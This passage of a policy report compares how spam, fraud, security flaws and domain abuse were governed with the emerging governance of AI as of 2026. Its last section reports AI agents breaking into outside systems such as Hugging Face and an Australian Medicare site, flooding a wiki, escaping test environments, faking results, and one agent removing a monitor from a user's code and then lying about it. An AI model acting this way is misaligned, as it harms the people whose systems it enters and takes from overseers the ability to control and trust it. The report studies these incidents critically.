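4. National response teams and security firms spread the warning under the CVE number. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, ordered federal civilian agencies to deal with the flaw before Christmas.
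5. The first fix proved incomplete, and Apache released three more versions by the end of the month.

The secrecy had already failed by 9 December. The network company Cloudflare later found attempts to use the flaw dating from 1 December. Although Alibaba had acted well, China's industry ministry suspended a partnership with the company because it had not told the ministry about the flaw promptly.

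The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel set up to study major incidents, reported on the case in 2022. It found less damage than many experts had feared and no significant attacks on critical infrastructure. The volunteers could not install their fix on other people's machines, and many owners don't know they have Log4j because it sits inside thousands of other products. The board therefore expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for perhaps a decade.

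### Ransomware and the catalogue's finances

Ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, can do damage even when a fix is available if the fix has not been installed. In March 2017, Microsoft fixed the flaw that the WannaCry ransomware used two months later, but the attack still disrupted about a third of England's health service trusts. Many later ransomware gangs got in with stolen passwords or through old flaws that already had CVE numbers.

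Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that ransomware victims paid $1.25 billion in 2023 and about $814 million in 2024. More victims refused to pay in 2024, and police in several countries seized the servers of LockBit, then one of the largest gangs. Police and victims probably deserve more credit for the drop in payments than the bodies that catalogue security flaws. Attacks continued, and $814 million is still a large sum for a crime that defenders have understood for many years.

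The CVE catalogue nearly lost its funding. On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned the catalogue's board that its US government contract would end the next day. CISA extended the contract for 11 months at the last moment. By then several board members had announced a foundation to make the catalogue independent, and in May the European Union opened its own vulnerability database. Security teams worldwide used the catalogue free of charge, and nearly all of them had left one government to pay for it. Several rival catalogues would be safer from budget cuts but could bring back the confusion over names that CVE was set up to end.

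### ICANN's rules on abusive domains

ICANN offers the best test of whether a technical body can make firms prevent harm, because it has contracts with them and can penalise them. Until April 2024 those contracts did not require registries and registrars to stop abuse. ICANN gives the example of .top, a domain where abuse had persisted for years. Under the new rules a firm must act promptly when it has good evidence that someone is using a name for phishing, malware or a botnet, or for spam that delivers one of these. The firms approved the rules themselves, with 80 per cent of the registries' votes and 94 per cent of the registrars' in favour, according to ICANN GAC's *DNS Abuse Mitigation*, a May 2026 briefing for the committee through which governments advise ICANN.

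In the first six months of enforcing its Domain Name System (DNS) abuse requirements, ICANN opened 192 investigations and issued two formal notices of breach, according to its *Enforcement of Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse Mitigation Requirements* (2025). By April 2026 it had opened nearly 530 investigations, which had contributed to action against more than 25,000 domains. These later figures are ICANN's own, as reported by the registrar NiceNIC in *ICANN Reports Two Years of DNS Abuse Enforcement* (2026).

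That number is small compared with the size of the problem. People registered nearly 85 million generic domains in 2025, and blocklists included 8.5 million of them by mid-May 2026, according to Interisle's *Malicious Registrations in the Domain Name Market* (2026). Interisle, a consulting firm, estimates that criminals may actually have bought 16.8 million, or 20 per cent of the total. Two years of ICANN's investigations thus dealt with about three domains for every thousand blocklisted from a single year's registrations.

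The comparison is somewhat unfair to ICANN, because registrars suspend many names without an investigation, perhaps to avoid one. Interisle's count is also open to doubt. A contributor to an ICANN mailing list who signs as karl (2026) objected that a blocklist entry is hearsay, which can help decide which names to look into but doesn't prove what anyone did with them. Blocklists do contain mistakes, but they would have to be wrong about nearly all 8.5 million names for the investigations to look adequate.

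Firms' record on abuse reports looks better when measured by whether they act than by how quickly. *ICANN’s anti-abuse measures look to be having the desired effect*, from the Dutch domain registry SIDN, reports that the share of abuse reports leading to successful intervention rose from 84 to 94 per cent by the end of 2024. DNS Research Federation's *DNS Abuse Mitigation Report* (2025) found that firms dealt with only 20 per cent of phishing and malware reports within 24 hours in early 2025, up from 13 per cent the previous September, and with 55 per cent within a week. A phishing page removed after ten days can count as a success in SIDN's figure even though it misses both the 24-hour and one-week limits.

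The 24-hour figure matters most to victims. Criminals typically use an address for about a day and then abandon it, according to the DNS Research Federation, so most late suspensions protect nobody. But the Federation's data begin five months after the rules took effect, so they cannot show how much of the improvement the rules caused. Bunton (2026), of the NetBeacon Institute, which also measures domain abuse, notes that it is often hard to tell who took a page down. A page that returns an error may be gone, or the website may be blocking visitors from the researcher's country.

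Interisle found that five registrars sold half of the blocklisted names, while some of their competitors grew without attracting much abuse. This concentration should make enforcement easier. But in September 2023 ICANN's board rejected proposals to publish which firms contributed most to abuse and to set a level of abuse that would trigger action automatically. Earlier that year, ICANN's staff had confirmed that its contracts did not limit bulk purchases of names, according to the previous edition of ICANN GAC's *DNS Abuse Mitigation*.

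Under a rule ICANN is now developing, a registrar that finds one malicious domain name in a customer's account would have to check the customer's other names. This seems an obvious step when criminals buy hundreds at a time. In October 2022, an ICANN team recommended making policy on malicious registrations. The working group on this rule got its charter in January 2026 and was still deliberating that May, and a second group, on bulk buying, will come later. Consensus among the affected firms takes time, and in this case delay does them very little harm.

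### Disputes at ICANN and a registry in crisis

Anyone harmed by an ICANN decision can ask an independent panel to review it. Sophia Bekele, an entrepreneur whose company applied to run .africa, argues in CircleID's *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory* that winning such a review often achieves nothing. A panel found that ICANN's board had broken its own bylaws in her case, yet a rival got the domain. She says that evidence of staff misconduct never went to trial because a court held her lawyers to an earlier statement that she had nowhere else to take her case. Dot Registry also won its review and recovered $235,000 in fees, but it did not get the domains it wanted. Namecheap, which sells domains, won on transparency, but the contracts it disputed did not change.

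Bekele was a party to the first of these cases, and the allegations about ICANN's staff are hers. The pattern she describes is partly by design, because the panels decide only whether ICANN followed its rules. A court reviewing a planning decision can similarly quash it without granting permission to build. Amazon, one of her own examples, is an exception to this pattern. It won a review in 2017 and eventually got .amazon over the objections of South American governments. But most applicants, unlike Amazon, can't afford years of litigation.

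The African regional registry, AFRINIC, has fared much worse. In 2019 it emerged that someone had taken about 4 million addresses by altering its records, apparently with inside help. AFRINIC then tried to recover about 6 million more from Cloud Innovation, a company that leased many of its addresses to users outside Africa. Cloud Innovation denied breaking its agreement and sued, and in 2021 a court in Mauritius, where AFRINIC is based, froze the registry's bank accounts. Dozens of lawsuits followed. The board lost its quorum in 2022, a court appointed a receiver in 2023, and an election in June 2025 collapsed in a dispute over proxy votes. Members elected a new board that September.

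African networks stayed online throughout, because routers can go on using addresses even when the registry has no board. The credit for this belongs more to the internet's design than to its institutions. The other registries and ICANN had no procedure for replacing a failed registry, since the rules they had agreed in 2001 covered only how to recognise a new one. ICANN could send strongly worded letters, but judges in Mauritius made the decisions that mattered.

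### The dispute about AI

Milton Mueller, a professor at Georgia Tech and a historian of ICANN, is the best-known defender of governance by non-state bodies. In a keynote published by the Internet Governance Project (2024), he argues that the usual word for the model, "multistakeholder", hides what was new about it. Many governments consult companies and charities, but ICANN and the registries made decisions themselves and enforced them through private contracts, while governments only advised. He admits that it was a struggle. In 2002 ICANN's own president called the experiment a failure and asked governments for help, and the United States did not give up its supervision until 2016.

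Mueller thinks ICANN's independence has since proved valuable. Georgia Tech's *How a Decades-Old Tech Battle Remains as Relevant Today as Ever*, an article about his 2025 book, cites ICANN's refusal to remove Russian domain names after the invasion of Ukraine. Refusing would have been harder for a body under one government's control. The article also mentions his criticisms of ICANN, including its slow policymaking and its handling of the attempted sale of the .org registry.

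In his book he suggests that ICANN's history should make people slower to assume that AI needs state control, but in the keynote he laughs at proposals for a global AI institution. He says AI has "no centralized root zone", and so nothing that would give everyone a reason to join. The two positions are compatible, because he expects looser networks of firms and volunteers to govern AI instead. But ICANN, his favourite example, is then weaker evidence for his view, because its authority came from the centralized root zone that he says AI lacks.

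Charles Mok, a research scholar at Stanford who has held posts in ICANN, reaches a similar view in *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?*, published in CircleID. Domain names must be unique, so somebody has to keep the list, and fees for the names fund the institution that does. Hardly anyone wants a single AI the way people once wanted a single worldwide internet, and most governments would like more competing systems, including their own.

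Bekele wrote her article as a reply to Mok, who she thought was offering ICANN as a model for AI. He answered in a comment that he had argued the opposite, and she then quoted a 2024 post in which he had called ICANN a "potential model". By March 2026 they agreed that AI governance should not copy ICANN, but they still disagree about how to judge ICANN's record. Mok values the place civil society had in ICANN from the start, which he thinks it lacks in AI governance. Bekele thinks a place means little if those who prove their case get no remedy. The reviews she cites support her on remedies, but they don't show that outsiders would have done better with no right of review.

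Geoff Huston, chief scientist at APNIC, the regional internet registry for Asia and the Pacific, criticizes the system as an insider. Huston (2025), in *Internet Governance*, observes that the United Nations' Internet Governance Forum was set up to discuss issues, not decide them, and that it never settled the dispute over America's role. He also questions how far the model was ever independent of states. The United States and friendly governments protected it from the UN's telecommunications agency for years, but Washington has now largely stopped doing so. Meanwhile, a few enormous companies took most of the profit and left the public to deal with the crime. He concludes that the attempt to have private firms protect the public interest "has failed, again", and expects governments to take over.

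Governments have not yet done so formally. The UN General Assembly reaffirmed the multistakeholder approach in December 2025, though more than a dozen states were unhappy with the text, according to CircleID's *Internet, Artificial Intelligence and the UN*. Huston's point about incentives matters most here, though he does not discuss AI. The point fits the evidence on domain abuse, where firms follow standards that keep them connected but are slow to follow rules that mostly help others.

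Some parts of the model depend more than others on a shared need for compatibility. The root zone, the address registries and protocol standards depend on it completely. AI can use protocol standards where one company's agents must work with another's software, but a common protocol does not stop an agent from doing damage through the connection. ICANN's contracts also depend on the root, since registrars sign them to sell names that work everywhere. Mark Datysgeld, who has followed ICANN for years, wrote in a comment on CircleID's *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance* that people can copy a model's weights, retrain them and avoid whatever rules they dislike. He thinks any chokepoints in AI are more likely to lie in the supply of computing power or in the large distribution platforms, and he doubts that even these would bind everyone.

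Security response depends least on compatibility. Microsoft and Apple sell rival systems, but both accept reports of flaws because their customers suffer if they don't and because the finder may publish. Response teams share warnings because the same criminals may attack any of them next. Apart from those warnings and a common list of names, they need little from one another. AI developers have similar reasons to cooperate, and Konstantinos Komaitis's proposed network of AI institutes would rely on much the same kind of cooperation. But a developer that received a warning would still need a fix that worked, and if the model were already on other people's computers, those people would also have to install the fix.

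## Why has the layered system worked better for some harms than for others?

The layered system works best when a firm that can stop a harm also loses money from it. Mail providers lose users if they let spam through, and card issuers have to refund customers for fraudulent charges. Meta, by contrast, collected advertising fees from people who were defrauding its users. A firm must also be able to recognise a harm and interrupt it, so money is only part of the explanation.

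The table compares the harms on these points. Fraud has two rows because defenders have controlled card fraud much better than scams in which victims make the payment themselves.

| Harm | Who bears it | Does the intermediary gain by stopping it? | How easy is it to recognise? | Main chokepoint | Years to an institution | Years to a law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Recipients and mail providers | Yes, it keeps users | Fairly easy, since copies look alike | Large mail providers; banks, for spam that sells goods | 3 (shared blocklist, 1997) | 9 (CAN-SPAM Act, 2003) |
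| Card fraud | Mostly card issuers | Yes, it avoids refunds | Fairly easy, from odd spending | Card issuers and networks | None: card networks already existed | None: the law came first, in the 1970s |
| Scams the victim pays | Victims; in Britain, now mostly payment firms | Little, unless it must refund | Hard, since the victim means to pay | Advertising platforms and receiving banks, in part | No effective one yet for investment scams | 7 (British act behind the refund rule, 2023) |
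| Terrorist content | Victims of attacks and the public | A little, through reputation | Easy for copies, hard for new material | Large platforms | 3 (GIFCT, 2017) | 7 (EU regulation, 2021) |
| Security flaws | Users of the software | Partly, since customers may leave | Hard to find, easy to confirm | The software's maker, for the fix only | Under 1 (CERT Coordination Center, 1988) | 36 (EU Cyber Resilience Act, 2024) |

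Each delay is counted from an early serious incident: the Green Card advertisement of 1994, the complaint by Which? about bank transfer scams in 2016, Islamic State's execution videos on social media in 2014 and the Morris worm of 1988. Other starting dates would give different delays. Fraud and hacking were already crimes, so "law" here means the first major American, British or EU statute aimed at each particular problem.

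Private institutions usually appeared within about three years, while legislators took seven or more to act. But these institutions can take years to work well. Spam still filled inboxes in 2004, seven years after the first shared blocklist, and GIFCT was two years old when the Christchurch video spread. With card fraud, legislation came first, so issuers had a reason to invest in security from the start.

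### When prevention pays

Suppose a scam campaign on a platform will cost its victims £1 million. The platform could stop it by spending £20,000 on reviewers and giving up £30,000 in advertising fees. If the platform bears none of the victims' losses, stopping the campaign leaves it £50,000 worse off. If it must cover more than 5 per cent of those losses, it would owe more than £50,000, so stopping the campaign saves it money. The law can therefore change the platform's decision without making it cover the whole loss.

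The share s has to be larger when scams are hard to recognise. If reviewers catch only one such campaign in ten, the platform must spend £200,000 on checks to stop one campaign and also give up £30,000 in fees, so s has to exceed 23 per cent.

Most of the successes fit this reasoning. Meta verified advertisers in Taiwan once it calculated that the fines would exceed its profit there. Apple began reviewing every program in its App Store after malicious software had plagued personal computers for years, and it wanted to sell phones to people who were tired of that problem.

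Some cases count against the hypothesis. Log4j's volunteers repaired their software very quickly although nobody was paying them and no law made them liable. The platforms that founded GIFCT had no legal duty to remove terrorist material. Both cases are only weak evidence against it, because the Log4j repair was a short emergency job and governments and advertisers were putting pressure on the platforms in 2017. Firms that do pay for harm but still fail to prevent it are a bigger problem for the hypothesis. British payment firms now refund most victims of transfer scams, yet losses rose in 2025.

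*The Networked Leviathan* (2023), Paul Gowder's book about how platforms govern their users, gives more examples of this kind. YouTube lost advertisers in 2017 after their advertisements appeared on extremist videos. Nike and Birkenstock stopped selling directly on Amazon because of counterfeits. Two years after many companies boycotted Facebook over white supremacist content, it was still showing advertisements beside such content, though Facebook said this was inadvertent. In 2022 Twitter found advertisements for companies such as Coca-Cola on accounts full of child sexual abuse material, even though fingerprint lists for that material had existed for years.

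Gowder, a law professor at Northwestern University who has consulted for Facebook, takes such cases as a sign that the companies were unable to do better, at least with the money they were then spending. But a boycott may cost a company less than the moderators it would have to hire, in which case the company could do better but has decided not to, based on the calculation above.

### Unable or unwilling

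Gowder traces platforms' failures to two problems, one of which is a lack of knowledge. In 2016 and 2017, Myanmar's military used Facebook to spread propaganda against the Rohingya minority while carrying out a genocide against them. Facebook had not built the capacity to moderate content in the language used for the incitement. Its staff were socially distant from the people who could see what was happening, and those people had little means or reason to report it to them.

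The other problem is self-control. A company may know that a measure would serve its long-term interests but still give in to government threats or the prospect of a quick profit. Gowder cites allegations that a Facebook vice-president, Joel Kaplan, blocked measures against extremism and misinformation in the United States, arguing that they would be biased against conservatives.

He admits that "unable" and "unwilling" are hard to tell apart. Amazon could pay experts to inspect every item in its warehouses for counterfeits, but the expense would ruin it, and few people would call it unwilling for refusing. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. He favours internal organisational changes or better technology for companies that are unable, and fines or antitrust action for those that are unwilling.

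Gowder proposes giving randomly chosen, well-paid groups of ordinary users access to internal information, a say in decisions about individual posts and, in some cases, a veto over new rules. This might have helped in Myanmar. It would probably help less with scam advertisements, and Gowder limits his argument to harms that the companies want to prevent. Meta counts as unwilling by that test, because it disbanded the team that had been cutting banned advertising from China.

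He also argues that platforms have a stronger natural motive to police honesty than card companies do. A shopper who buys rubbish with a card would have lost as much by paying cash, so does not blame the card, but people will abandon a marketplace full of cheats. By that reasoning, eBay and Facebook should be better governors than American Express. But card issuers did better at dealing with stolen card numbers, most likely because the law made them pay.

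### Liability in the United States

American law mostly does not hold platforms liable for what their users do. In 1995 a New York court held that an online service called Prodigy could be liable for a user's libel, partly because it moderated its message boards. The ruling made moderation a legal risk, and Congress responded the next year with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Section 230 generally shields technology companies from liability for content that users publish (Howe, 2023, *Supreme Court rules Twitter not liable for ISIS content*). It also protects companies that remove material in good faith. Both protections leave moderation largely to each firm's commercial judgement. This works better for spam, which mail providers have a commercial reason to block, than for fraudulent advertisements, which earn platforms money.

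The Supreme Court had a chance to narrow the shield in 2023 and decided the leading case on other grounds. The family of Nawras Alassaf, one of 39 people killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub in 2017, sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. A statute of 2016 lets victims sue anyone who aids and abets an act of international terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". According to the official summary in Justia's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the Court looked for three things:

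1. Somebody whom the defendant helped committed a wrongful act. The family had shown this.
2. The defendant knew that it was playing some part in a wider illegal enterprise. The family had adequately alleged this too.
3. The defendant knowingly and substantially assisted the wrongful act itself. Here the claim failed. The family did not allege that the gunman had used the platforms to plan the attack or that the companies had given Islamic State special treatment, and the recommendation software treated its videos like any others.

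The justices unanimously called the companies' conduct "passive nonfeasance" and found no duty to cut off customers who use a service for illegal purposes. They feared that the opposite ruling would make any communications provider liable merely for knowing that wrongdoers used its service. In a companion case, Gonzalez v. Google, they declined to decide how far Section 230 reaches and sent the case back to the lower court.

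Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* contrasts this ruling with Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project, a 2010 decision in which the same court read the ban on "material support" for terrorists very broadly. Gowder notes that the ban covers human rights groups that advise a listed organisation on lawful, peaceful methods. American law is thus stricter with a small charity that trains a listed organisation than with a large platform that fails to remove that organisation's videos.

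Copyright works differently, even though the country and the platforms are the same. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a platform avoids liability for users' infringements only if it follows a set procedure for removing material when a rights holder complains. Platforms responded by enforcing copyright actively, and YouTube built a system that looks for copyrighted material before anyone complains. Gowder thinks the result is too much enforcement. Some American police officers have played Taylor Swift songs while people filmed them, apparently hoping that YouTube would take the videos down. Liability does change what platforms do, but a platform that is liable only for leaving material up will remove too much.

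### Duties and fines in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires large platforms to assess every year how their services could cause harm, take reasonable measures against it and submit to an independent audit. A platform may break these rules if its system for catching harmful advertisements is poor, but not merely because it misses one. The European Commission can fine platforms up to 6 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover.

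By early December 2026 the Commission had made 20 preliminary findings of a breach but had fined only three firms, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. X must pay €120 million and the online marketplace Temu €200 million. AliExpress received the largest fine, €550 million, in July for failing to stop the sale of counterfeit, unsafe and illegal products (Stan 2026, *AliExpress fine*). Critics call the Commission hesitant, but it replies that its decisions have to survive in court and that it wants better services, not fines for their own sake.

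The case about scam ads on Facebook and Instagram shows how slow this is. The Commission opened proceedings in April 2024 and published a preliminary finding 32 months later, on 3 December 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to curb scam ads under digital rules*. According to the finding, Meta named scam ads as a risk in each of its first four annual assessments, the risk stayed largely the same throughout, and Meta did not do enough to detect fake accounts that post these ads in bulk. Meta rejects the finding and can still contest it.

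Meta's revenue in 2025 was more than $200 billion, so its maximum fine under the DSA would be over $12 billion, which is more than the $7 billion a year that Meta estimated it was earning worldwide from the most suspicious advertisements. A fine the size of AliExpress's would equal about a month of that income. The DSA can change Meta's calculation only if Meta expects a fine near the maximum.

In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay nearly $16.7 billion to settle a lawsuit by most US states, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*. If that figure is right, the settlement is well over ten times the total of all DSA fines. The states accused Meta of designing features to hook children and hiding its research on the harm, so they were challenging the company's own conduct and not just its users' posts.

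Britain's Online Safety Act allows fines of up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, but the regulator, Ofcom, has had trouble collecting them. By October 2026 it had launched 41 investigations and imposed 11 fines, of which firms had paid only two, according to LBC's *Tech firms have paid just two of 11 online safety fines*. Of the nine unpaid fines, one was under appeal and one was not yet due. Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told MPs that the real test was how firms behaved. Of the nine services that had not paid, two pornography sites had introduced proper age checks, four services had blocked British users, and three were still available and had not addressed the risks.

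Small foreign sites can ignore a fine more easily than Meta can. Cybernews' *Ofcom hits porn sites with $1.1M in fines over age verification failures* describes a later round of penalties, totalling £875,000, against four pornography providers whose sites now all block British visitors. In a letter to a House of Lords committee, Griffiths (2026), Ofcom's director for online safety, asked for the power to seek a court order over an unpaid fine alone. Such orders can cut off a site's income from Britain or block the site there. Ofcom wants to put pressure on the intermediaries that a site depends on, much as brand owners did with the pill sellers' banks.

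### Governing through firms

Dean Ball described this way of regulating in spring 2024, before most of these fines, in the Hyperdimensional essay *Who Governs the Internet?* He argues that Western governments act as "a kind of meta-regulator" over companies that do the real regulating, often unwillingly. His main example is Apple's App Store, whose rules kept malware off phones and came to govern a large part of the digital economy. India banned TikTok by ordering Apple and Google to remove it from their stores, and China restricted privacy software the same way. The EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law, required Apple to allow rival app stores, but the EU did not want to police those stores itself, so it left that to Apple too.

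Ball sees the same habit in American state laws on age checks for social media. No government offers a reliable identity document for use online, so the platforms must work out how to tell children from adults. If a child evades the check with a virtual private network, which disguises the user's location, the state can sue the platform.

He objects that the threat of huge fines discourages new companies, that many of the rules may not work, and that children who get around them learn that the law is incompetent. He compares the arrangement to Congress's habit of handing decisions to federal agencies, which he thinks produced unaccountable bureaucracies, and he expects the same from technology companies. He wants governments to build their own technical capacity instead of telling others to do the hard part, but he doesn't say how.

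The case for delegation starts from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's 1970 argument that the law should place the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. Online, that is often the intermediary. Mail providers see spam arrive, employ engineers and can change a filter within minutes. Their contracts also apply across borders, where a police force has no authority. Governments could not plausibly hire enough staff to match what companies remove. Authorities across the EU issued only hundreds of orders to remove terrorist content in 2025, while Facebook removed more than a million copies of the Christchurch video in a day.

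Delegation is therefore hard to avoid for routine decisions. But a decision that is easy for the firm may harm someone else, as when YouTube deleted videos of Syria's war. Ball's remedy is better suited to checking the firms' work. A regulator with its own engineers could sample what users see, make test purchases and judge whether the firms' estimates are honest. "Against their will" also describes Meta better than it describes the card issuers and mail providers, which needed little urging once they bore the losses themselves.

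### Faults in the evidence

Regulators have trouble judging firms' work partly because the figures are poor, in much the same ways for every harm. The commonest fault is to count removals instead of exposure. When the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* referred to billions of views of scam advertisements, Meta answered that it had removed 159 million such advertisements in 2025. It added that it had found 92 per cent of them before anyone reported them, according to Help Net Security's *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads* (2026). Both sides could be right. In this invented example, a platform improves its filter while scammers double their efforts:

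| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Scam advertisements submitted | 100 million | 200 million |
| Removed before anyone sees them | 80 million | 170 million |
| Left up | 20 million | 30 million |
| Views of scam advertisements, at 100 each | 2 billion | 3 billion |
| Views of all content | 10 trillion | 20 trillion |
| Prevalence | 0.02 per cent | 0.015 per cent |

Removals more than double, and the platform can truthfully say it found every scam it removed before a user complained. Yet users see 50 per cent more scams. Prevalence still falls, because the platform has grown faster than the scams on it.

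User surveys don't rely on what platforms report about themselves, but they have faults too. Nation.Cymru's *Online safety laws has so far not helped protect children in UK* reports that an Ofcom survey of children found no significant change in the proportion who encountered harmful content during the first nine months of the new child safety duties. That is discouraging, but the survey counted children who saw at least one harmful item in four weeks, and this measure can hide an improvement. If such items reached children at random, averaging five each, about 99 per cent would see at least one, and 92 per cent still would if platforms halved the number of items.

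Much of the evidence comes from the firms being judged. Google provides the figure for Gmail's success, and Meta wrote the risk assessments that the Commission is now criticising. In October 2026 the Commission accepted a plan in which Temu promises to use "reliable metrics" of whether its measures reduce risk, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law*. Temu will collect those metrics itself. Some of the most informative evidence on spam and fraud came from outsiders who bought pills with their own cards or obtained documents Meta hadn't meant to publish.

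Displacement makes local results look better than they are. If a measure removes 100 scams and 60 reappear elsewhere, the real gain is 40, but the authority usually sees only the 100. Advertisements that Meta blocked in Taiwan went to users in other countries. Temu punishes the store and not the trader, so a trader whose store closes can keep selling through his other stores, according to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds Temu In Breach Of The Digital Services Act* (2026). A pornography site that blocks British visitors counts as a success for Ofcom, though children elsewhere can still open it.

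Firms' figures also leave out the burdens that firms pass to users. Until Meta agreed to change its system in late 2026, reporting illegal content on Facebook or Instagram took 11 to 20 clicks, and a warning advised users to consult a lawyer first. The new procedure should take two clicks. The old one took up users' time and may also have made Meta's statistics look better, since the count of reports left out people who gave up halfway. Meta had cited a fall in user reports as evidence that scams were declining.

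Finally, comparison cases are rare. A law usually applies to every firm in a country on the same day, and spending, technology and criminals' habits change at the same time. The most informative evidence has come from exceptions, such as two groups of jihadist accounts that Twitter treated differently, or two kinds of bank fraud with different refund rules. Platforms could produce many more comparisons, because they can try a measure on some users and not on others. Meta tested advertiser verification, but the public learned the result only because Reuters obtained the documents.

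## Which layers does AI already have, and how did they perform in 2026?

By December 2026 advanced AI was governed by customs, private institutions and laws. Most of the restraint still came from the companies that build the models, since they wrote the safety rules, ran most of the tests and decided how much outsiders could see. Few binding laws were in force, and the European Commission, which had some of the widest powers, had so far only asked the companies questions. In the summer of 2026 several developers disclosed that their own AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers, which tested all three layers.

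### Custom

AI developers inherited the software industry's custom of reporting security flaws privately to whoever can fix them. On 5 July 2026, OpenAI's staff found that agents in a test had taken control of a program the company used internally. The staff told JFrog, the program's maker, about the flaw the next day, according to OpenAI's August technical report.

Developers had no established custom for telling people that an AI agent had broken into their systems, so OpenAI used the existing one for reporting security flaws. In June one of its agents had entered a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. In September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible, about a "security vulnerability". Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports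 that the email went to an address for tip-offs from the public. The email explained that an OpenAI model had got into the server, but it was the same kind of message, sent to the same kind of inbox, as a stranger's report of a website flaw. Nobody at the agency read it until the following afternoon.

A custom of reporting misalignment, meaning model behaviour that the developer or user did not intend, began to form that month after outsiders embarrassed OpenAI. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective described how OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The next day, OpenAI admitted that it had not disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took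 over a wiki* (2026). It published the rules on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months.

The framework is voluntary, but OpenAI has used it to disclose unflattering news, or at least continued to disclose it. *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied*, a Vanguard USA article that cites The Verge, describes an October disclosure that the agent had removed a monitoring tool from a user's code and then denied it, which outsiders probably would not have discovered.

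Employees have also tried to create a norm about speed. In July AI company employees published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and in September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay with nearly the same title. Between the two, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) accepted the need for "pacing capabilities when needed" to keep safeguards ahead of the risks, though "when needed" leaves the decision with the company. The wording spread quickly, but the break-in at Hugging Face may have contributed more to that than the letter did.

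### Institutions

A safety framework is a document in which a developer lists the dangerous capabilities it will test for and the safeguards it will apply if it finds them. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. The developer writes the framework, judges whether a model has reached a threshold, and can change the text. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI said it would review the case with two of its own bodies, the Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group.

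In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew a promise of this kind without needing anyone's permission. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors were doing. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A respectable argument for the change is that a careful developer that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But the commitment now lapses in a close race, when a company has the most reason to cut corners.

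On 25 July, OpenAI halted all training and use of the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, and it delayed other large training runs. A company can evidently pause when it wants to, but this pause came after the harm, and OpenAI chose how long it lasted.

Developers also publish reports on customers who misuse their models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counted more than 40 networks the company had disrupted since February 2024, or about two a month, including scammers, hackers and covert propaganda operations. Like a platform's count of deleted posts, the figure leaves out whatever the company missed. The reports also cover misuse by outsiders, whereas in the most serious incidents of 2026 the agents were working on tasks the developer had set.

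The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, is AI's closest equivalent to GIFCT or FIRST. Its members share information about threats and weaknesses in their models, but the forum cannot make a member stop a test or compensate a victim.

Outside evaluators can investigate a developer's conduct if the developer lets them in. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI under control. Three people worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The resulting analysis is 91 pages long, compared with 37 for OpenAI's own report. OpenAI could redact the analysis, but METR states that, except where noted, the company removed nothing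 important to the conclusions.

The main restriction was that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period covers the attack itself, but not the warnings OpenAI received in May, June and early July, or the week it took afterwards to realise that its own agents were responsible. The outside investigators therefore examined the agents' behaviour but not that of OpenAI's managers, which the company is reviewing itself.

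A reader who commented on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong accused OpenAI of taking full credit for an independent investigation after setting extremely restrictive terms. The reader wanted investigators to have the same access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates an American air crash, required by law if companies won't grant it. METR has asked for something similar. It has documented 44 incidents in which major developers' agents defied their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. For the worst cases, it wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and study their training data, which is far more than the investigation's six days of supervised access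 allowed.

Several governments run testing institutes too. The best known is Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which examines models before release, largely by agreement with their developers. In the United States, a centre at the standards agency NIST and two security agencies published ten sensible but voluntary practices on 16 October for managing incidents during training and testing. They include attacking the controls before relying on them and routing any network access an agent needs through a monitored gateway.

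Institutes of this kind can also cause the trouble they exist to prevent. During AISI's own runs in July, malicious code reached an outside open-source project, whose maintainer rejected it. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, included independent evaluators in her list of organisations whose agents had got out of control, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

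Australia's experience shows the limits of advice. On 11 August ASD (2026), the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, warned organisations that AI agents might quickly find and exploit weaknesses in their online services. It recommended that a person approve and monitor what agents do. When it gave this advice, nobody in the government knew that an agent had entered the Medicare site almost eight weeks earlier.

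### Laws

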